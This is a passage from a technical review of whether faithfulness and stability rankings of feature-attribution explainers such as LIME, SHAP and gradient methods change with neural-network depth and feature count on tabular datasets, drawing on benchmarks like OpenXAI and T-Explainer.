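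PGI's small noise favours sensitivity explainers, so these scores don't show that SHAP describes the MLP badly. Gaudel and colleagues explain that LIME approximates the gradient, often coarsely, while SHAP divides the difference from a baseline among the features. They therefore consider the two "complementary methods rather than competitors". LIME's steady lead over SHAP could come from PGI favouring LIME at every depth.

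### Where the ties break

The hidden layers have a clearer effect within the two groups. Under logistic regression, SHAP and Gradient × Input never differ by more than 0.001, as expected, at least for the linear score, if SHAP uses a baseline of zero. With the MLP, Gradient × Input leads SHAP by 0.017 on the synthetic data, 0.014 on Pima Diabetes and 0.010 on Give Me Some Credit, but trails it by 0.004 on COMPAS.

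Integrated Gradients also scores lower than Vanilla Gradients on the synthetic data (0.102 against 0.116), probably because each synthetic cluster has its own important features. Integrated Gradients averages slopes along a path from the baseline to a row, and that path can cross regions where the network relies on other features. PGI, however, tests only the row's immediate surroundings. On real data, the two methods' scores differ by at most 0.004.

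German Credit is the only dataset on which the groups switch order. Under logistic regression, all six explainers tie at 0.026, although their PGU scores differ slightly, at 0.035 for the sensitivity explainers and 0.040 for SHAP and Gradient × Input. With the MLP, Gradient × Input reaches 0.065 and SHAP 0.063, while the other four score between 0.053 and 0.057.

The standard error of each MLP score is 0.004. If the averages were independent, the gap of 0.008 between Gradient × Input and SmoothGrad would be 1.4 standard errors of the difference. The comparison could be more precise because all the explainers use the same rows, but the row-by-row differences needed to check this are unpublished. The test set is also small. German Credit has 1,000 rows, and accuracies of 64.0 and 61.5 per cent are consistent with a test set of 200.

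The MLP is a poor classifier here. About 70 per cent of applicants in German Credit are good risks, so always predicting "good" would be more accurate than either model. Agarwal and colleagues weighted the classes during training, which can lower accuracy in exchange for better balance between the classes. SHAP's advantage might disappear if another training run produced a different function, but we can't tell from the table because it includes only one MLP for the dataset.

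Agarwal and colleagues conclude in their summary that Vanilla Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME are the most faithful explainers on PGI, averaged over all datasets and models. The average is correct, but it would mislead someone who wants to explain an MLP trained on German Credit.

### Stability

The benchmark measures stability as the logarithm of the average relative input stability (RIS) over the test rows, and lower scores are better. Judging by their size, the scores appear to use natural logarithms, so a difference of 1 means the average RIS differs by a factor of about 2.7. Each cell below gives the score for logistic regression, then for the MLP.

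| Dataset | Vanilla Gradients | SmoothGrad | SHAP | LIME | Random, both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 2.49 → 5.29 | 9.69 → 31.27 | 9.35 → 10.55 | 9.10 → 21.11 | 11.58 |
| German Credit | −0.01 → 3.18 | 8.87 → 11.57 | 10.01 → 11.80 | 9.59 → 11.77 | 12.84 |
| Adult Income | 3.75 → 5.73 | 11.41 → 13.33 | 11.36 → 13.31 | 11.35 → 10.83 | 12.95 |
| COMPAS | 2.33 → 4.68 | 11.39 → 17.33 | 10.02 → 10.55 | 10.64 → 15.23 | 13.11 |
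| Give Me Some Credit | 2.77 → 4.44 | 10.52 → 10.35 | 9.25 → 9.94 | 10.44 → 9.77 | 11.47 |

The ranking stays broadly the same when hidden layers are added. Vanilla Gradients is still far ahead of the three explainers that draw random samples, and Integrated Gradients does better than Vanilla Gradients. With the MLP, Integrated Gradients scores 2.16 on German Credit, 2.47 on HELOC, 3.59 on COMPAS, 3.63 on Give Me Some Credit and 4.11 on Framingham, where lower is better. Each score is about 1 below that of Vanilla Gradients. Integrated Gradients also ranks first on all eight datasets on relative representation stability, which divides by the change in the first hidden layer.

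Integrated Gradients loses some of its lead on relative output stability, which divides by the change in the predicted probability. It ranks first on all eight datasets under logistic regression but on only four with the MLP. Vanilla Gradients leads 3.24 to 4.34 on German Credit with the MLP, and on the other three datasets where Integrated Gradients doesn't rank first, the leaders are within their standard errors of each other. So even the most consistent winner's rank depends partly on the choice of stability score.

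Both methods became less stable in absolute terms on every dataset that has scores for both models. For Vanilla Gradients, the average RIS grew by a factor of 2 on HELOC and 45 on Framingham, with the other datasets in between. The argument about rough gradients predicts an increase, but the MLPs also differ from logistic regression in how confident their predictions are, and confidence affects RIS too.

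Logistic regression shows that second effect. Vanilla Gradients has RIS scores above zero on this model, so the benchmark must differentiate the probability p rather than the linear score. The gradient of the linear score is the same set of coefficients for every row, which would give a RIS of zero. The gradient of p is p(1 − p) times those coefficients, so moving the row changes the attribution's length but never the order of the features. On this model, the lead of Integrated Gradients over Vanilla Gradients means only that the length of its attribution changes more slowly. A user who reads the order of the features would see no difference in stability.

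### LIME against SHAP

Most of the changes in ranking are between LIME and SHAP, and they don't follow one pattern. On the synthetic data, LIME is slightly more stable than SHAP with logistic regression (9.10 against 9.35) but much less stable with the MLP (21.11 against 10.55). Framingham shows a similar change, with LIME going from 8.95 to 26.56 and SHAP from 9.64 to 16.77. On Adult Income, the two are almost equal with logistic regression (11.35 and 11.36), but LIME is more stable with the MLP (10.83 against 13.31). On Give Me Some Credit, LIME goes from clearly less stable than SHAP to slightly more stable. The order doesn't change on German Credit or COMPAS, although LIME and SHAP are almost equal on German Credit with the MLP.

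As hidden layers are added, SHAP gains on LIME on the synthetic data and Framingham, while LIME gains on SHAP on Adult Income and Give Me Some Credit. This suggests that adding layers has no general effect on how the two methods compare, since a general effect should favour the same method on most datasets.

Kendall's tau makes the ranking look more stable. Over all six explainers, the RIS orders for the two models agree perfectly on German Credit and COMPAS (τ = 1), and τ is 0.87 on Give Me Some Credit. But nine of the 15 pairs compare an explainer that uses random samples with one that doesn't, and the gap between those groups is too wide for the hidden layers to close. The one pair that did switch matters to someone choosing between LIME and SHAP.

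### A few rows can decide an average

Some of the MLP scores are worse than those of random attributions, which seems impossible at first. On the synthetic data, SmoothGrad is at 31.27 and random attributions are at 11.58, so SmoothGrad's average RIS is more than 300 million times higher. The standard errors suggest how this can happen. A standard error normally carries over to a logarithm by dividing it by the average, and for an average over many rows

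(standard error / average)² ≈ Σ pᵢ²,

where pᵢ is the share of the total that comes from row i. The largest share must be at least as big as this sum. For SmoothGrad on the synthetic data, the reported error is 1.00, so a single row supplies practically the whole total. For LIME it is 0.89, and one row supplies between 79 and 89 per cent.

Without that row, LIME's score would still be about 19, so at least one more row must have an extreme value. Still, LIME's apparent collapse on the synthetic data may involve only a handful of about 1,000 rows. The median would show whether a typical explanation also became less stable, but the benchmark reports averages. The Adult Income result is more reliable. SHAP's error there is 0.09, so no row supplies more than about a tenth of the total, and LIME's error is only 0.01.

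Very confident predictions are a likely cause of the extreme rows. RIS divides by the length of the attribution, and where the probability is almost exactly 1, its gradient is almost exactly zero. Suppose that the network's score for a row is 20, which gives p(1 − p) = 0.000000002. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of 50 noisy copies and gives an attribution close to zero. For a neighbouring row, one of the 50 copies happens to land where the probability is 0.5 and p(1 − p) = 0.25. If the raw score has the same slope in both places, the attribution becomes more than two million times longer, and the log RIS for that row is about 25.

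LIME can fail in the same way, because it fits a line to outputs that are nearly all equal until one of its samples reaches a steeper region. SHAP is partly protected because its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline prediction, so they can't all be close to zero unless those two predictions are nearly equal or the scores cancel. That would explain why SHAP stays at 10.55 on the synthetic data, but Agarwal and colleagues do not report testing this.

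If this explanation is right, the reversal depends more on the model's confidence than on its depth. Training a logistic regression until its predictions are extreme could produce the same failures, and regularising the MLP could prevent them.

### Very small perturbations

The stability test magnifies sampling error because it changes each row so little. As a rough estimate, with features around 0.5 and noise of 0.00001, the row is about 50,000 times longer than the change made to it. The natural logarithm of 50,000 is 10.8, so any explainer whose attribution changes by roughly its own length between two runs scores near 11. The random baseline scores between 11.5 and 13.1.

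The scores under logistic regression suggest that sampling error accounts for most of SmoothGrad's measured instability. If SmoothGrad used the same noise for a row and its neighbour, it would average almost identical gradients and score close to Vanilla Gradients. But its RIS on the synthetic data is about 1,300 times that of Vanilla Gradients, so it seems to draw new noise for each explanation. Fixing the seed once at the start of the experiment would make the published table reproducible but still give the two rows different noise.

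If the perturbations were 0.01 instead, the effect of pure sampling error would be 1,000 times smaller, which lowers a log score by 6.9. On HELOC with the MLP, that would reduce LIME's score from 10.42 to about 3.5, close to Vanilla Gradients' 3.53. This assumes that Vanilla Gradients' score would stay the same, but it could easily rise, because a larger step is more likely to cross into another linear piece of the network. The widest and most consistent gap in the stability results might therefore disappear with a more realistic perturbation.

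### What changed between 2022 and the revision

The 2022 results are a useful comparison because they cover the same kinds of model on many of the same datasets. On Adult Income, the PGI ranking under logistic regression was SmoothGrad, LIME, Gradient × Input and SHAP, with Vanilla Gradients and Integrated Gradients tied for last. The order was the same with the MLP, so adding hidden layers did not change the ranking. OpenXAI's public leaderboard still shows these older figures.

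The revision changed the order for the MLP. Vanilla Gradients and Integrated Gradients scored 0.29 in 2022, below the random baseline of 0.46, but are now among the leaders at 0.230 and 0.233. SHAP and Gradient × Input had been well above Vanilla Gradients and are now level with random attributions. Kendall's tau between the two MLP rankings is −0.07, counting ties as neither agreement nor disagreement. Retraining the models and changing the settings altered the ranking much more than the step from logistic regression to an MLP, which had left it unchanged.

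In the 2022 results for HELOC, LIME was the least stable of the six explainers on RIS under logistic regression (4.53) but the second most stable with the MLP (1.19). SmoothGrad was the most stable for both models, and tau between the two rankings was only 0.20. In the revised results, LIME's score instead rises slightly, from 9.86 under logistic regression to 10.42 with the MLP, and SmoothGrad is the least stable of the six under logistic regression. The revision therefore doesn't support the idea that hidden layers make LIME more stable.

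### Evidence from other networks

Guo and colleagues also found LIME ahead of SHAP on an MLP. On their dataset of wholesale customers, the mean rank over ten faithfulness metrics (1 is best) was 2.7 for LIME, 4.9 for Vanilla Gradients, 5.2 for Integrated Gradients and 8.9 for KernelSHAP. They suggest that many explainers do badly on correlation-based metrics because their perturbation procedures are too complex for such a simple model. If so, perturbation methods should do better as networks become more complex. But this explanation doesn't fit their own results well, since LIME, which perturbs heavily, has a better faithfulness correlation than Vanilla Gradients, which doesn't perturb at all. Because these results come from a single MLP, they can't show whether adding layers would change the ranking.

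*When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) examines the robustness of explanations of neural networks trained on tabular data, but it covers only network-specific methods, such as DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients. It excludes LIME and SHAP because of their "known instability", so it cannot show whether that instability changes with the network.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares explanations of a linear model with those of an MLP that has one hidden layer. The inputs are features extracted from another model by a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to split activity into many rarely active parts. About 87 per cent of the input values are zero. Adding a layer can change how an explanation is computed as well as the model being explained. The study computes Integrated Gradients exactly for the linear model but approximates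 the integral for the MLP, so any difference between the two results could include numerical error. The SHAP test for the MLP also covers only a filtered set of features, so comparing it with results for the full set would mix the effect of depth with the effect of the number of features.

### Attention models

The clearest claim that a more complex network makes explanations less faithful comes from *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022). The paper studies a different kind of model, attention models, which assign a weight to each word or image region when they combine information. It covers nine datasets and six tasks, from classifying the sentiment of a text to answering questions about images. Its nine explainers include Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients, but not LIME or SHAP.

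Their test checks the sign of an attribution:

1. find the word or region with the largest score, ignoring sign;
2. remove it and measure the drop in the model's confidence, ΔC = f(x) − f(x without it);
3. count a violation if the score and ΔC have opposite signs.

A positive score should mean that the word supported the prediction, so removing the word should lower the model's confidence. Liu and colleagues found violations of this rule for most explainers. Raw attention weights did worst because they are never negative, so they can't mark a word that counts against the prediction. Liu and colleagues name two main factors behind the violations, the complexity of the model's architecture and the explainer's ability to identify the sign of a word's effect.

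The earlier sawtooth example shows how extra layers could cause a violation. At x₁ = 0.4, replacing x₁ with zero lowers the output by 0.8 whether the network has one hidden layer or three. With one layer, Gradient × Input gives x₁ a score of 0.8 and passes the test. With three layers, the slope is −8, so the score is −3.2, which is a violation. Integrated Gradients gives 0.8 and passes in both cases. A metric based on signs could therefore favour Integrated Gradients more strongly in a deeper network, if that network learned a function as rough as the sawtooth.

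The study's results make it plausible that complexity affects faithfulness, but they don't show that a third or fourth hidden layer would reorder LIME, SHAP and the gradient-based explainers for an MLP on a loan dataset. Architectural complexity covers more than the number of layers. The study's attention models include recurrent networks, convolutional networks and transformers, which differ in how they process the input and combine its parts. Removing a word can also leave an ungrammatical sentence, a problem with no close parallel when one column of a table changes.

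### Depth on its own

Measuring the effect of depth would require training MLPs with different numbers of hidden layers on the same tabular dataset and ranking the same explainers on each network. No such experiment seems to be widely known, though one may exist. The nearest substitute is the OpenXAI comparison, which covers only models with zero and two hidden layers.

Those points differ in several ways at once. The MLP for the synthetic data has 20 inputs, 200 hidden units and more than 12,000 weights, while the logistic regression has about 20 weights. The MLP is also 8.6 percentage points more accurate, reacts more strongly to noise, and may be much more confident about some rows. A single wide hidden layer might produce the same changes. The benchmark also has only one trained MLP per dataset, so it doesn't measure how much the ranking varies between networks of the same depth trained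 from different random weights.

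## Does the ranking change when the dataset has more features?

SHAP's rank changes most clearly. On MLPs with three hidden layers, SHAP was more stable than LIME on a dataset with 4 features but far less stable on one with 20, apparently because the software switched from exact calculation to random sampling. Gradient-based explainers need no such switch and were usually more stable than both. Faithfulness rankings also differ between datasets, but not consistently with the number of features. Most of the evidence comes from comparing unrelated datasets, and the one experiment that adds features to an otherwise unchanged problem leaves out LIME.

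### From 4 features to 20

Ortigossa, Dias and colleagues (2024) make the most direct comparison in *T-Explainer*. Their explainer, also called T-Explainer, estimates the gradient by moving each feature slightly up and down and uses no random numbers. They compared it with established explainers on MLPs with three hidden layers of 64 units, training one on each of two synthetic datasets with 1,000 rows. One dataset has 4 features, two of which are pure noise. The other has 20 features and comes from the OpenXAI generator.

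They measured relative input stability (RIS, lower is better) with a version of the original formula, which divides the change in each score by that score. They also explained the same row repeatedly and recorded how far a single attribution differed from the average across runs.

| Explainer | Mean RIS, 4 features | Mean RIS, 20 features | Variation between runs, 4 features | Variation between runs, 20 features |
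|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | 9.8 | 63.4 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 19.3 | 28.4 | 0 | 0 |
| SHAP | 38.6 | 7,272 | 0 | 0.2 |
| LIME | 127.1 | 125.6 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| T-Explainer | 6.0 | 26.2 | 0 | 0 |

SHAP's mean RIS grew by a factor of 188, while LIME's barely changed. Among the four established explainers, SHAP and LIME swapped places, and so did Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients. Kendall's tau between the two rankings is only 0.33.

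T-Explainer ranked first both times, but its inventors chose the settings and adapted the metrics. They had less at stake in the order of the other four explainers, so that order is more informative.

SHAP's fall appears to come from random sampling. With 4 features, SHAP returned the same attribution on every run. With 20, a single run could differ from the average by 0.2, which is a lot for scores that divide up a difference between two probabilities. Ortigossa and colleagues explain that SHAP uses a deterministic algorithm when there are few features and random sampling when there are many. RIS magnifies the resulting errors, especially on features with scores near zero.

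The study also tested TreeSHAP on tree ensembles, where it calculates Shapley values from the structure of the trees, without sampling. On the same two datasets, its mean RIS was 38.0 with 4 features and 37.8 with 20. This control is imperfect because a tree ensemble is a different function from an MLP, but the result shows that Shapley values need not become unstable when a dataset has 20 features instead of 4.

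Perturbation size probably didn't cause the reversal either. The test limited perturbations to half the shortest distance between any two rows in the dataset. That distance is normally longer with more features, so the 20-feature test allowed larger perturbations, which should reduce the effect of sampling error.

The swap between Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients is much weaker evidence. With 20 features, Gradient × Input has a mean RIS of 63.4, but its highest RIS is 11,815. If the mean covers one value for each of the 200 test rows, the row with the highest value contributes 59 of the 63.4. Without each explainer's worst row, the means are 4.3 for Gradient × Input and 17.0 for Integrated Gradients, the same order as with 4 features. SHAP and LIME still clearly swap places when their worst rows are left out.

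DeepLIFT matches Gradient × Input almost exactly on every dataset in the paper. The two methods normally differ on ReLU networks, as they did in the example ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1), so the DeepLIFT software may have fallen back on ordinary gradients. Treating DeepLIFT as a separate explainer would effectively count Gradient × Input twice.

### Real datasets with 4 to 28 features

Ortigossa and colleagues also trained the three-layer network on four real datasets. The feature counts here are from before encoding, and they used a reduced version of the German Credit data with nine features.

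| Dataset | Features | Integrated Gradients | Gradient × Input | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banknote Authentication | 4 | 1.5 | 4.4 | 9.3 | 468 |
| German Credit | 9 | 59.5 | 63.2 | 131.1 | 14,044 |
| HELOC | 23 | 4.2 | 33.7 | 3.8 | 1,330 |
| HIGGS (particle collisions) | 28 | 49.7 | 79.9 | 90.0 | 5,213 |

SHAP ranks last on all four datasets, and the only change in the order is that LIME moves just ahead of Integrated Gradients on HELOC. Mean RIS doesn't rise steadily with the number of features, since every explainer is less stable on German Credit (9 features) than on HELOC (23 features).

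SHAP also comes last on Banknote, which seems to contradict the sampling explanation because the dataset has only 4 features and SHAP showed no variation between runs. But a single test row could explain this ranking. SHAP's highest RIS there is about 130,000, which contributes about 473 to the mean over 275 test rows, enough to account for the entire mean of 468. Without that row, SHAP's mean would be between 0 and 14, which could put it on either side of LIME. The reported Banknote ranking is therefore weak evidence of how the methods compare on a typical row.

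On German Credit, SHAP varied by 0.21 between runs, as much as on the 20-feature synthetic data. The software was evidently sampling, probably because encoding the five categorical features created more columns.

On HELOC, SHAP varied less between runs than LIME (0.015 against 0.093), yet its mean RIS was almost 350 times as high. Variation between runs therefore doesn't fully explain the difference in RIS. Attributions near zero inflate RIS but not variation between runs, which uses the raw distance between attributions.

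### Faithfulness does not follow the feature count

The study's faithfulness metric has the same name as OpenXAI's prediction gap (PGI) but works differently. It keeps the top k features, sets all the others to zero, and computes

1 − |f(x) − f(x with only the top k features)|,

so a high score means that the top features are enough to reproduce the prediction.

On the synthetic data, SHAP is the most faithful of the established explainers with both 4 and 20 features. With 20 features and k = 9, it scores 0.672, against 0.550 for Gradient × Input and 0.454 for both Integrated Gradients and LIME. SHAP keeps this lead even though it lost the most stability. This can happen if sampling errors mostly reorder unimportant features, or if they are too small to remove the important ones from the top nine.

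SHAP does much worse on real data. With k = 9, it comes last of the four in faithfulness on both HELOC and HIGGS, which have more features than the 20-feature synthetic data. But it also comes last on Banknote with k = 3, and Banknote has only 4 features. Since SHAP ranks both best and worst on 4-feature datasets, the feature count can't explain its rank.

Some of the scores carry almost no information. On the 4-feature synthetic data, LIME, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input all score 0.497 with k = 1. If half the rows have a predicted probability near 0 and half near 1, a model that gives every row the same probability scores about 0.5. Setting the other features to zero may have made the predictions nearly the same for every row, in which case the metric couldn't distinguish the three explainers.

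The paper also tests whether an explainer's scores, added to the average prediction, reproduce the model's output to within 0.1. Integrated Gradients passes on 47.7 per cent of rows with 4 features, the highest rate of the four established explainers, but on only 16.6 per cent with 20, behind Gradient × Input and SHAP. Integrated Gradients doesn't sample, so sampling can't explain the drop. Its scores add up to the model's output minus the prediction at its own baseline, but the test adds them to the average prediction. If those two predictions are further apart on the 20-feature data, Integrated Gradients fails more often even when its scores add up exactly as designed.

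### Three hidden layers against five

The same study includes networks with five hidden layers only for HELOC and HIGGS. Comparing a five-layer network on HIGGS with a three-layer network on Banknote would change the depth, the number of features and the dataset at once. Comparing depths within one dataset keeps the other two fixed.

| Explainer | HELOC, 3 layers | HELOC, 5 layers | HIGGS, 3 layers | HIGGS, 5 layers |
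|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 4.2 | 7.2 | 49.7 | 101.1 |
| Gradient × Input | 33.7 | 66.0 | 79.9 | 123.9 |
| LIME | 3.8 | 40.0 | 90.0 | 130.8 |
| SHAP | 1,330 | 1,757 | 5,213 | 4,309 |

HIGGS gives the cleaner test of depth because both networks have 64 units in every layer. It also comes closer to isolating depth than OpenXAI's comparison of logistic regression with an MLP, because both HIGGS networks are nonlinear. The two added layers made Integrated Gradients, Gradient × Input and LIME less stable on average, but the order of the four explainers did not change, nor did their order by relative output stability (ROS). However, the study has only one network of each depth, and the deeper one was less accurate (66.8 against 69.6 per cent).

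On HELOC, going from three layers to five moves Integrated Gradients ahead of LIME on RIS but behind it on ROS, so which explainer seems to benefit from the larger network depends on the metric. On ROS, where lower is better, Integrated Gradients scores 401 to LIME's 627 with three layers, and 19,283 to LIME's 935 with five. The five-layer network is also wider, with 512 hidden units instead of 192, so depth alone may not explain these changes.

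Faithfulness depends on k, the number of features the metric keeps. With k = 9, SHAP rises from last to second on both datasets as the network deepens, although its lead over LIME on HELOC is only 0.0004. With k = 1, SHAP comes last for both five-layer networks. Results for a single value of k could therefore mislead readers about whether depth helps SHAP.

### 32 datasets with the same sampling budget

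*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* covers a much wider range of feature counts, from 4 to 1,776 across 32 datasets. It compares LIME, KernelSHAP and Feature Ablation on logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost, a library for boosted tree ensembles. Its results can show how a fixed budget affects sampling, but they aren't evidence about MLPs because it includes no neural networks.

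LIME and KernelSHAP each use 200 samples per explanation, regardless of the number of features. The benchmark groups its results by the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms, and by whether all three models classified a row correctly or all three got it wrong. This gives 20 groups. KernelSHAP has a higher average Faithfulness Estimate than LIME in 19 of them, while LIME has a lower average sensitivity, meaning more stable attributions, in all 20. Selectivity, a second faithfulness metric that removes features in order of importance, barely differs between the explainers.

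LIME's low faithfulness and high stability may both come from its kernel width of 0.1. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the 200 copies have a combined weight of only about 0.02 with 4 features, and far less with more features. The ridge penalty would then pull every score towards zero, which would make the scores look stable if the metric doesn't rescale them. The paper's discussion also gives the kernel width as a possible cause.

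Across the datasets, the number of features has a weak to moderate correlation with faithfulness and average sensitivity, and a correlation of 0.71 with complexity. Complexity is the entropy of an attribution,

complexity = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is feature i's share of the total score. Its highest possible value is ln d, which is 1.4 for 4 features and 7.5 for 1,776. Part of the correlation is therefore built into the metric. One dataset also has far more features than any of the others, which can have a large effect on a correlation across 32 points.

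These correlations don't show whether the explainers' ranking changes, and the paper doesn't sort its rankings by feature count. Complexity can be a rough substitute for feature count, though sampling noise also raises complexity by spreading the scores. The table shows the rows that all three models misclassified, ordered by KernelSHAP's average complexity.

| F1 score of the models (%) | Complexity of KernelSHAP | Faithfulness Estimate, KernelSHAP | Faithfulness Estimate, LIME |
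|---|---|---|---|
| 80–85 | 2.59 | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| 50–55 | 2.64 | 0.53 | −0.10 |
| 55–60 | 2.77 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| 60–65 | 2.90 | 0.49 | −0.03 |
| 65–70 | 3.22 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| 70–75 | 3.56 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| 90–95 | 3.82 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 85–90 | 3.83 | 0.37 | −0.02 |
| 75–80 | 4.71 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| 95–100 | 5.22 | 0.21 | 0.50 |

KernelSHAP's lead shrinks as complexity rises, with a correlation of −0.88 across the ten groups (−0.73 for correctly classified rows). KernelSHAP falls behind only in the last group, where its complexity is at least 5.14 for every model. Complexity is measured as entropy, and a value that high requires more than 170 features, so KernelSHAP had barely more samples than scores to estimate.

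A fixed sampling budget explains this pattern better than the number of features alone. Feature Ablation makes more queries when there are more features, and its Faithfulness Estimate is highest in the last group, at 0.99. The metric favours Feature Ablation, but this score shows that the metric doesn't necessarily fall when there are many features. More samples might therefore restore KernelSHAP's lead. The groups also differ in their datasets and models, and the last one may contain very few of either, so the effect is worth testing but isn't established.

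The last group also raises a question about the feature counts. Only one dataset has more than 150 features by the paper's count, and that dataset probably produced the complexity values above 7 in another group. The paper may have counted features before encoding. Since the explainers work on the encoded columns, that would make all its correlations less accurate.

### The same order on five networks

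In *Beyond single-model XAI*, Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) compare LIME, SHAP and DeepLIFT on five datasets, with one neural network per dataset. Their robustness score is the average Spearman correlation between the attribution for a row and the attributions for its neighbours, so higher is better. To create a neighbour, they move the row's numerical features about 5 per cent of the way towards a real row from a nearby cluster, and occasionally replace a categorical value. They keep only neighbours with the same predicted class as the original row.

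| Dataset | Features | LIME | SHAP | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White wine | 9 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| Adult Income | 12 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.85 |
| Bank marketing | 14 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Cancer | 15 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.98 |
| HELOC | 16 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.84 |

The ranking is the same on all five datasets. OpenXAI's stability tests used perturbations so small that they could have exaggerated the gap between sampling and gradient-based explainers. Here the perturbations are larger and more realistic, and the score doesn't divide by the distance between the rows, but DeepLIFT is still far ahead.

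A range of 9 to 16 features is too narrow to show whether the number of features has an effect, and there is no sign of one in the scores. LIME does best on the cancer data, with 15 features, and worst on Adult Income, with 12. Its two highest scores are on the datasets without categorical features, so the type of feature may matter more than the number.

SHAP's scores are surprisingly low for so few features. Nine features have only 512 subsets, so an exact calculation would take little compute. The appendix that reports these scores doesn't list the sampling budgets, and a larger budget might improve SHAP's result. Spearman correlation also weights the order of unimportant features as heavily as the order of important ones, so small sampling errors can lower it sharply even if the top three features never change.

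### Adding irrelevant features to one problem

Comparing different datasets can't isolate the effect of the number of features. In *A quantitative benchmark of neural network feature selection methods*, Passemiers, Folco and colleagues (2024) come closer by keeping the labelling rule fixed and adding random features. In their RING dataset, a row is positive if two of its features place it on a ring. In XOR, it is positive if exactly one of two features is above 0.5. Each dataset has 1,000 rows and between 2 and 2,048 features in total. They train an MLP with two hidden layers of 16 units on each version.

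Passemiers and colleagues run each explainer on the held-out rows, average the absolute scores for each feature, and count how many of the truly relevant features rank at the top. The explainers include Vanilla Gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, Gradient × Input, DeepLIFT, Feature Ablation and Shapley Value Sampling, which adds features one at a time in random orders. All of them get worse as the number of irrelevant features grows, but the researchers find no significant differences between them.

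The main reason is probably that the networks themselves predict poorly. On RING, they are close to guessing with more than 32 features, so even a faithful explainer can't find the relevant ones. The experiment shows that adding features can make explanations useless for finding the real causes of a label without changing the ranking of explainers. It can't show what happens when a network still predicts well with 2,048 features.

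Averaging over rows also hides some of the differences that other studies measure. Sampling errors add a similar amount to the average absolute score of every irrelevant feature, so the relevant features still rank highest if their scores are large enough. An explainer could therefore rank features well overall and still give an unstable explanation for each row.

The experiment has no results for LIME. A conference abstract by Alkhonini and Fkih (2026) does cover LIME, using XAI-Bench, a benchmark with known correct explanations. They report that explainers perform worse as the number of features grows, especially LIME, and that correlation between features affects explanations more than the choice of method does. The abstract gives no scores, so the size of the effect is unknown, and it doesn't state whether LIME had more samples on the datasets with more features.

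### When the budget grows with the dataset

Some versions of SHAP use more queries as the number of features grows. Captum, a widely used library of explainers, runs Shapley Value Sampling with 25 random feature orders by default, according to Passemiers and colleagues. Since each order adds every feature once, the number of queries is about 25 times the number of features, or 225 for 9 features and 8,975 for 359. This doesn't guarantee an accurate result, but it avoids KernelSHAP's problem of having fewer samples than features.

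In *BEExAI*, Sithakoul, Meftah and Feutry (2024) use this version in a benchmark of 53 datasets with 3 to 359 features. They train a three-layer network with 128 neurons per layer on each dataset and average the results over five random seeds. On four faithfulness metrics, Shapley Value Sampling ranks first on more than 59 per cent of the datasets, while no other explainer exceeds 12 per cent. On stability, Vanilla Gradients ranks first on 52 per cent of the datasets, followed by Shapley Value Sampling on 38 per cent.

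That result is very different from SHAP's last place in the T-Explainer study. The two benchmarks use different networks, datasets and metrics, so the number of queries may not be the only reason for the difference. But a general claim that SHAP becomes unstable on larger datasets doesn't fit both results.

The choice of Shapley estimator already matters with few features. The paper's one full table is for Diamonds, a regression dataset with 9 features. Shapley Value Sampling has the highest faithfulness correlation, at 0.884, and KernelSHAP comes fourth of six at 0.773, behind Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. Shapley Value Sampling and KernelSHAP estimate the same Shapley values, so most of the gap between them must come from how they do it, including how many queries they make.

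BEExAI's summary combines all the datasets, so it doesn't show whether the ranking changes with the number of features. If Shapley Value Sampling ranks first on 59 per cent of them, it could be doing so regardless of feature count or mainly on datasets with few features. Sithakoul and colleagues have published the results for each dataset, so sorting those by feature count would be an easy next step.

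### Thousands of features and more

When a dataset has enough features, some explainers can no longer be included in the comparison. In *A Reproducible and Unified Benchmark of Deep Learning Feature Selection*, Meng, Sun and colleagues simulated data with 26,000 genes and with 350,000 genetic variants. They ran all the explainers on the gene data. On the variant data, they ran DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP, a gradient-based approximation of SHAP, but left out LIME, Feature Ablation and Occlusion because these methods were computationally infeasible.

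With 350,000 features, Feature Ablation would take 350,000 queries for a single row, or 350 million for 1,000 rows. LIME without a penalty would need at least 350,000 perturbed copies, which would take up about 490 gigabytes in single precision. Computing gradients requires neither that many queries nor that much storage, although each pass through the network becomes slower as the first layer grows.

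LIME did run on real variant data from cancer patients, so genetic data doesn't in itself rule it out. Its peak memory for breast cancer was 40 gigabytes, close to DeepLIFT's 42. Using fewer variants, adding a penalty or limiting the number of samples can make LIME feasible, but the last two bring back the problem of estimating too many scores from too few samples.

The team also tested methods that select features during training, and these did best overall. *A Reproducible and Unified Benchmark of Deep Learning Feature Selection* concludes that post-hoc explainers are more useful for interpreting and auditing a model than for choosing a small set of features. As with RING and XOR, an explainer's low score at choosing features may partly reflect what the network failed to learn.

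Benchmarks on datasets with this many features tend to compare only explainers that use gradients. In *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics*, Reynolds and Pan trained feed-forward networks to predict height from more than half a million variants in about 300,000 people. They compared Vanilla Gradients, GradientSHAP, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients. A ranking of these four can help someone choose among gradient-based methods, but it leaves out LIME and KernelSHAP, so it can't confirm or overturn a ranking that includes them from a 20-column table.

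## Can the ranking change while depth and feature count stay fixed?

The ranking can change with the rule that determines the labels. In a benchmark that used one network design and 20 features throughout, LIME ranked first of four standard explainers when the labels followed a linear rule and last when they depended on interactions between features. Changing the metric, baseline or data preparation can also change the ranking. A different ranking on a second dataset is therefore weak evidence about the effect of depth or feature count unless similar rules determine the labels in both datasets.

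### One network design, three tasks

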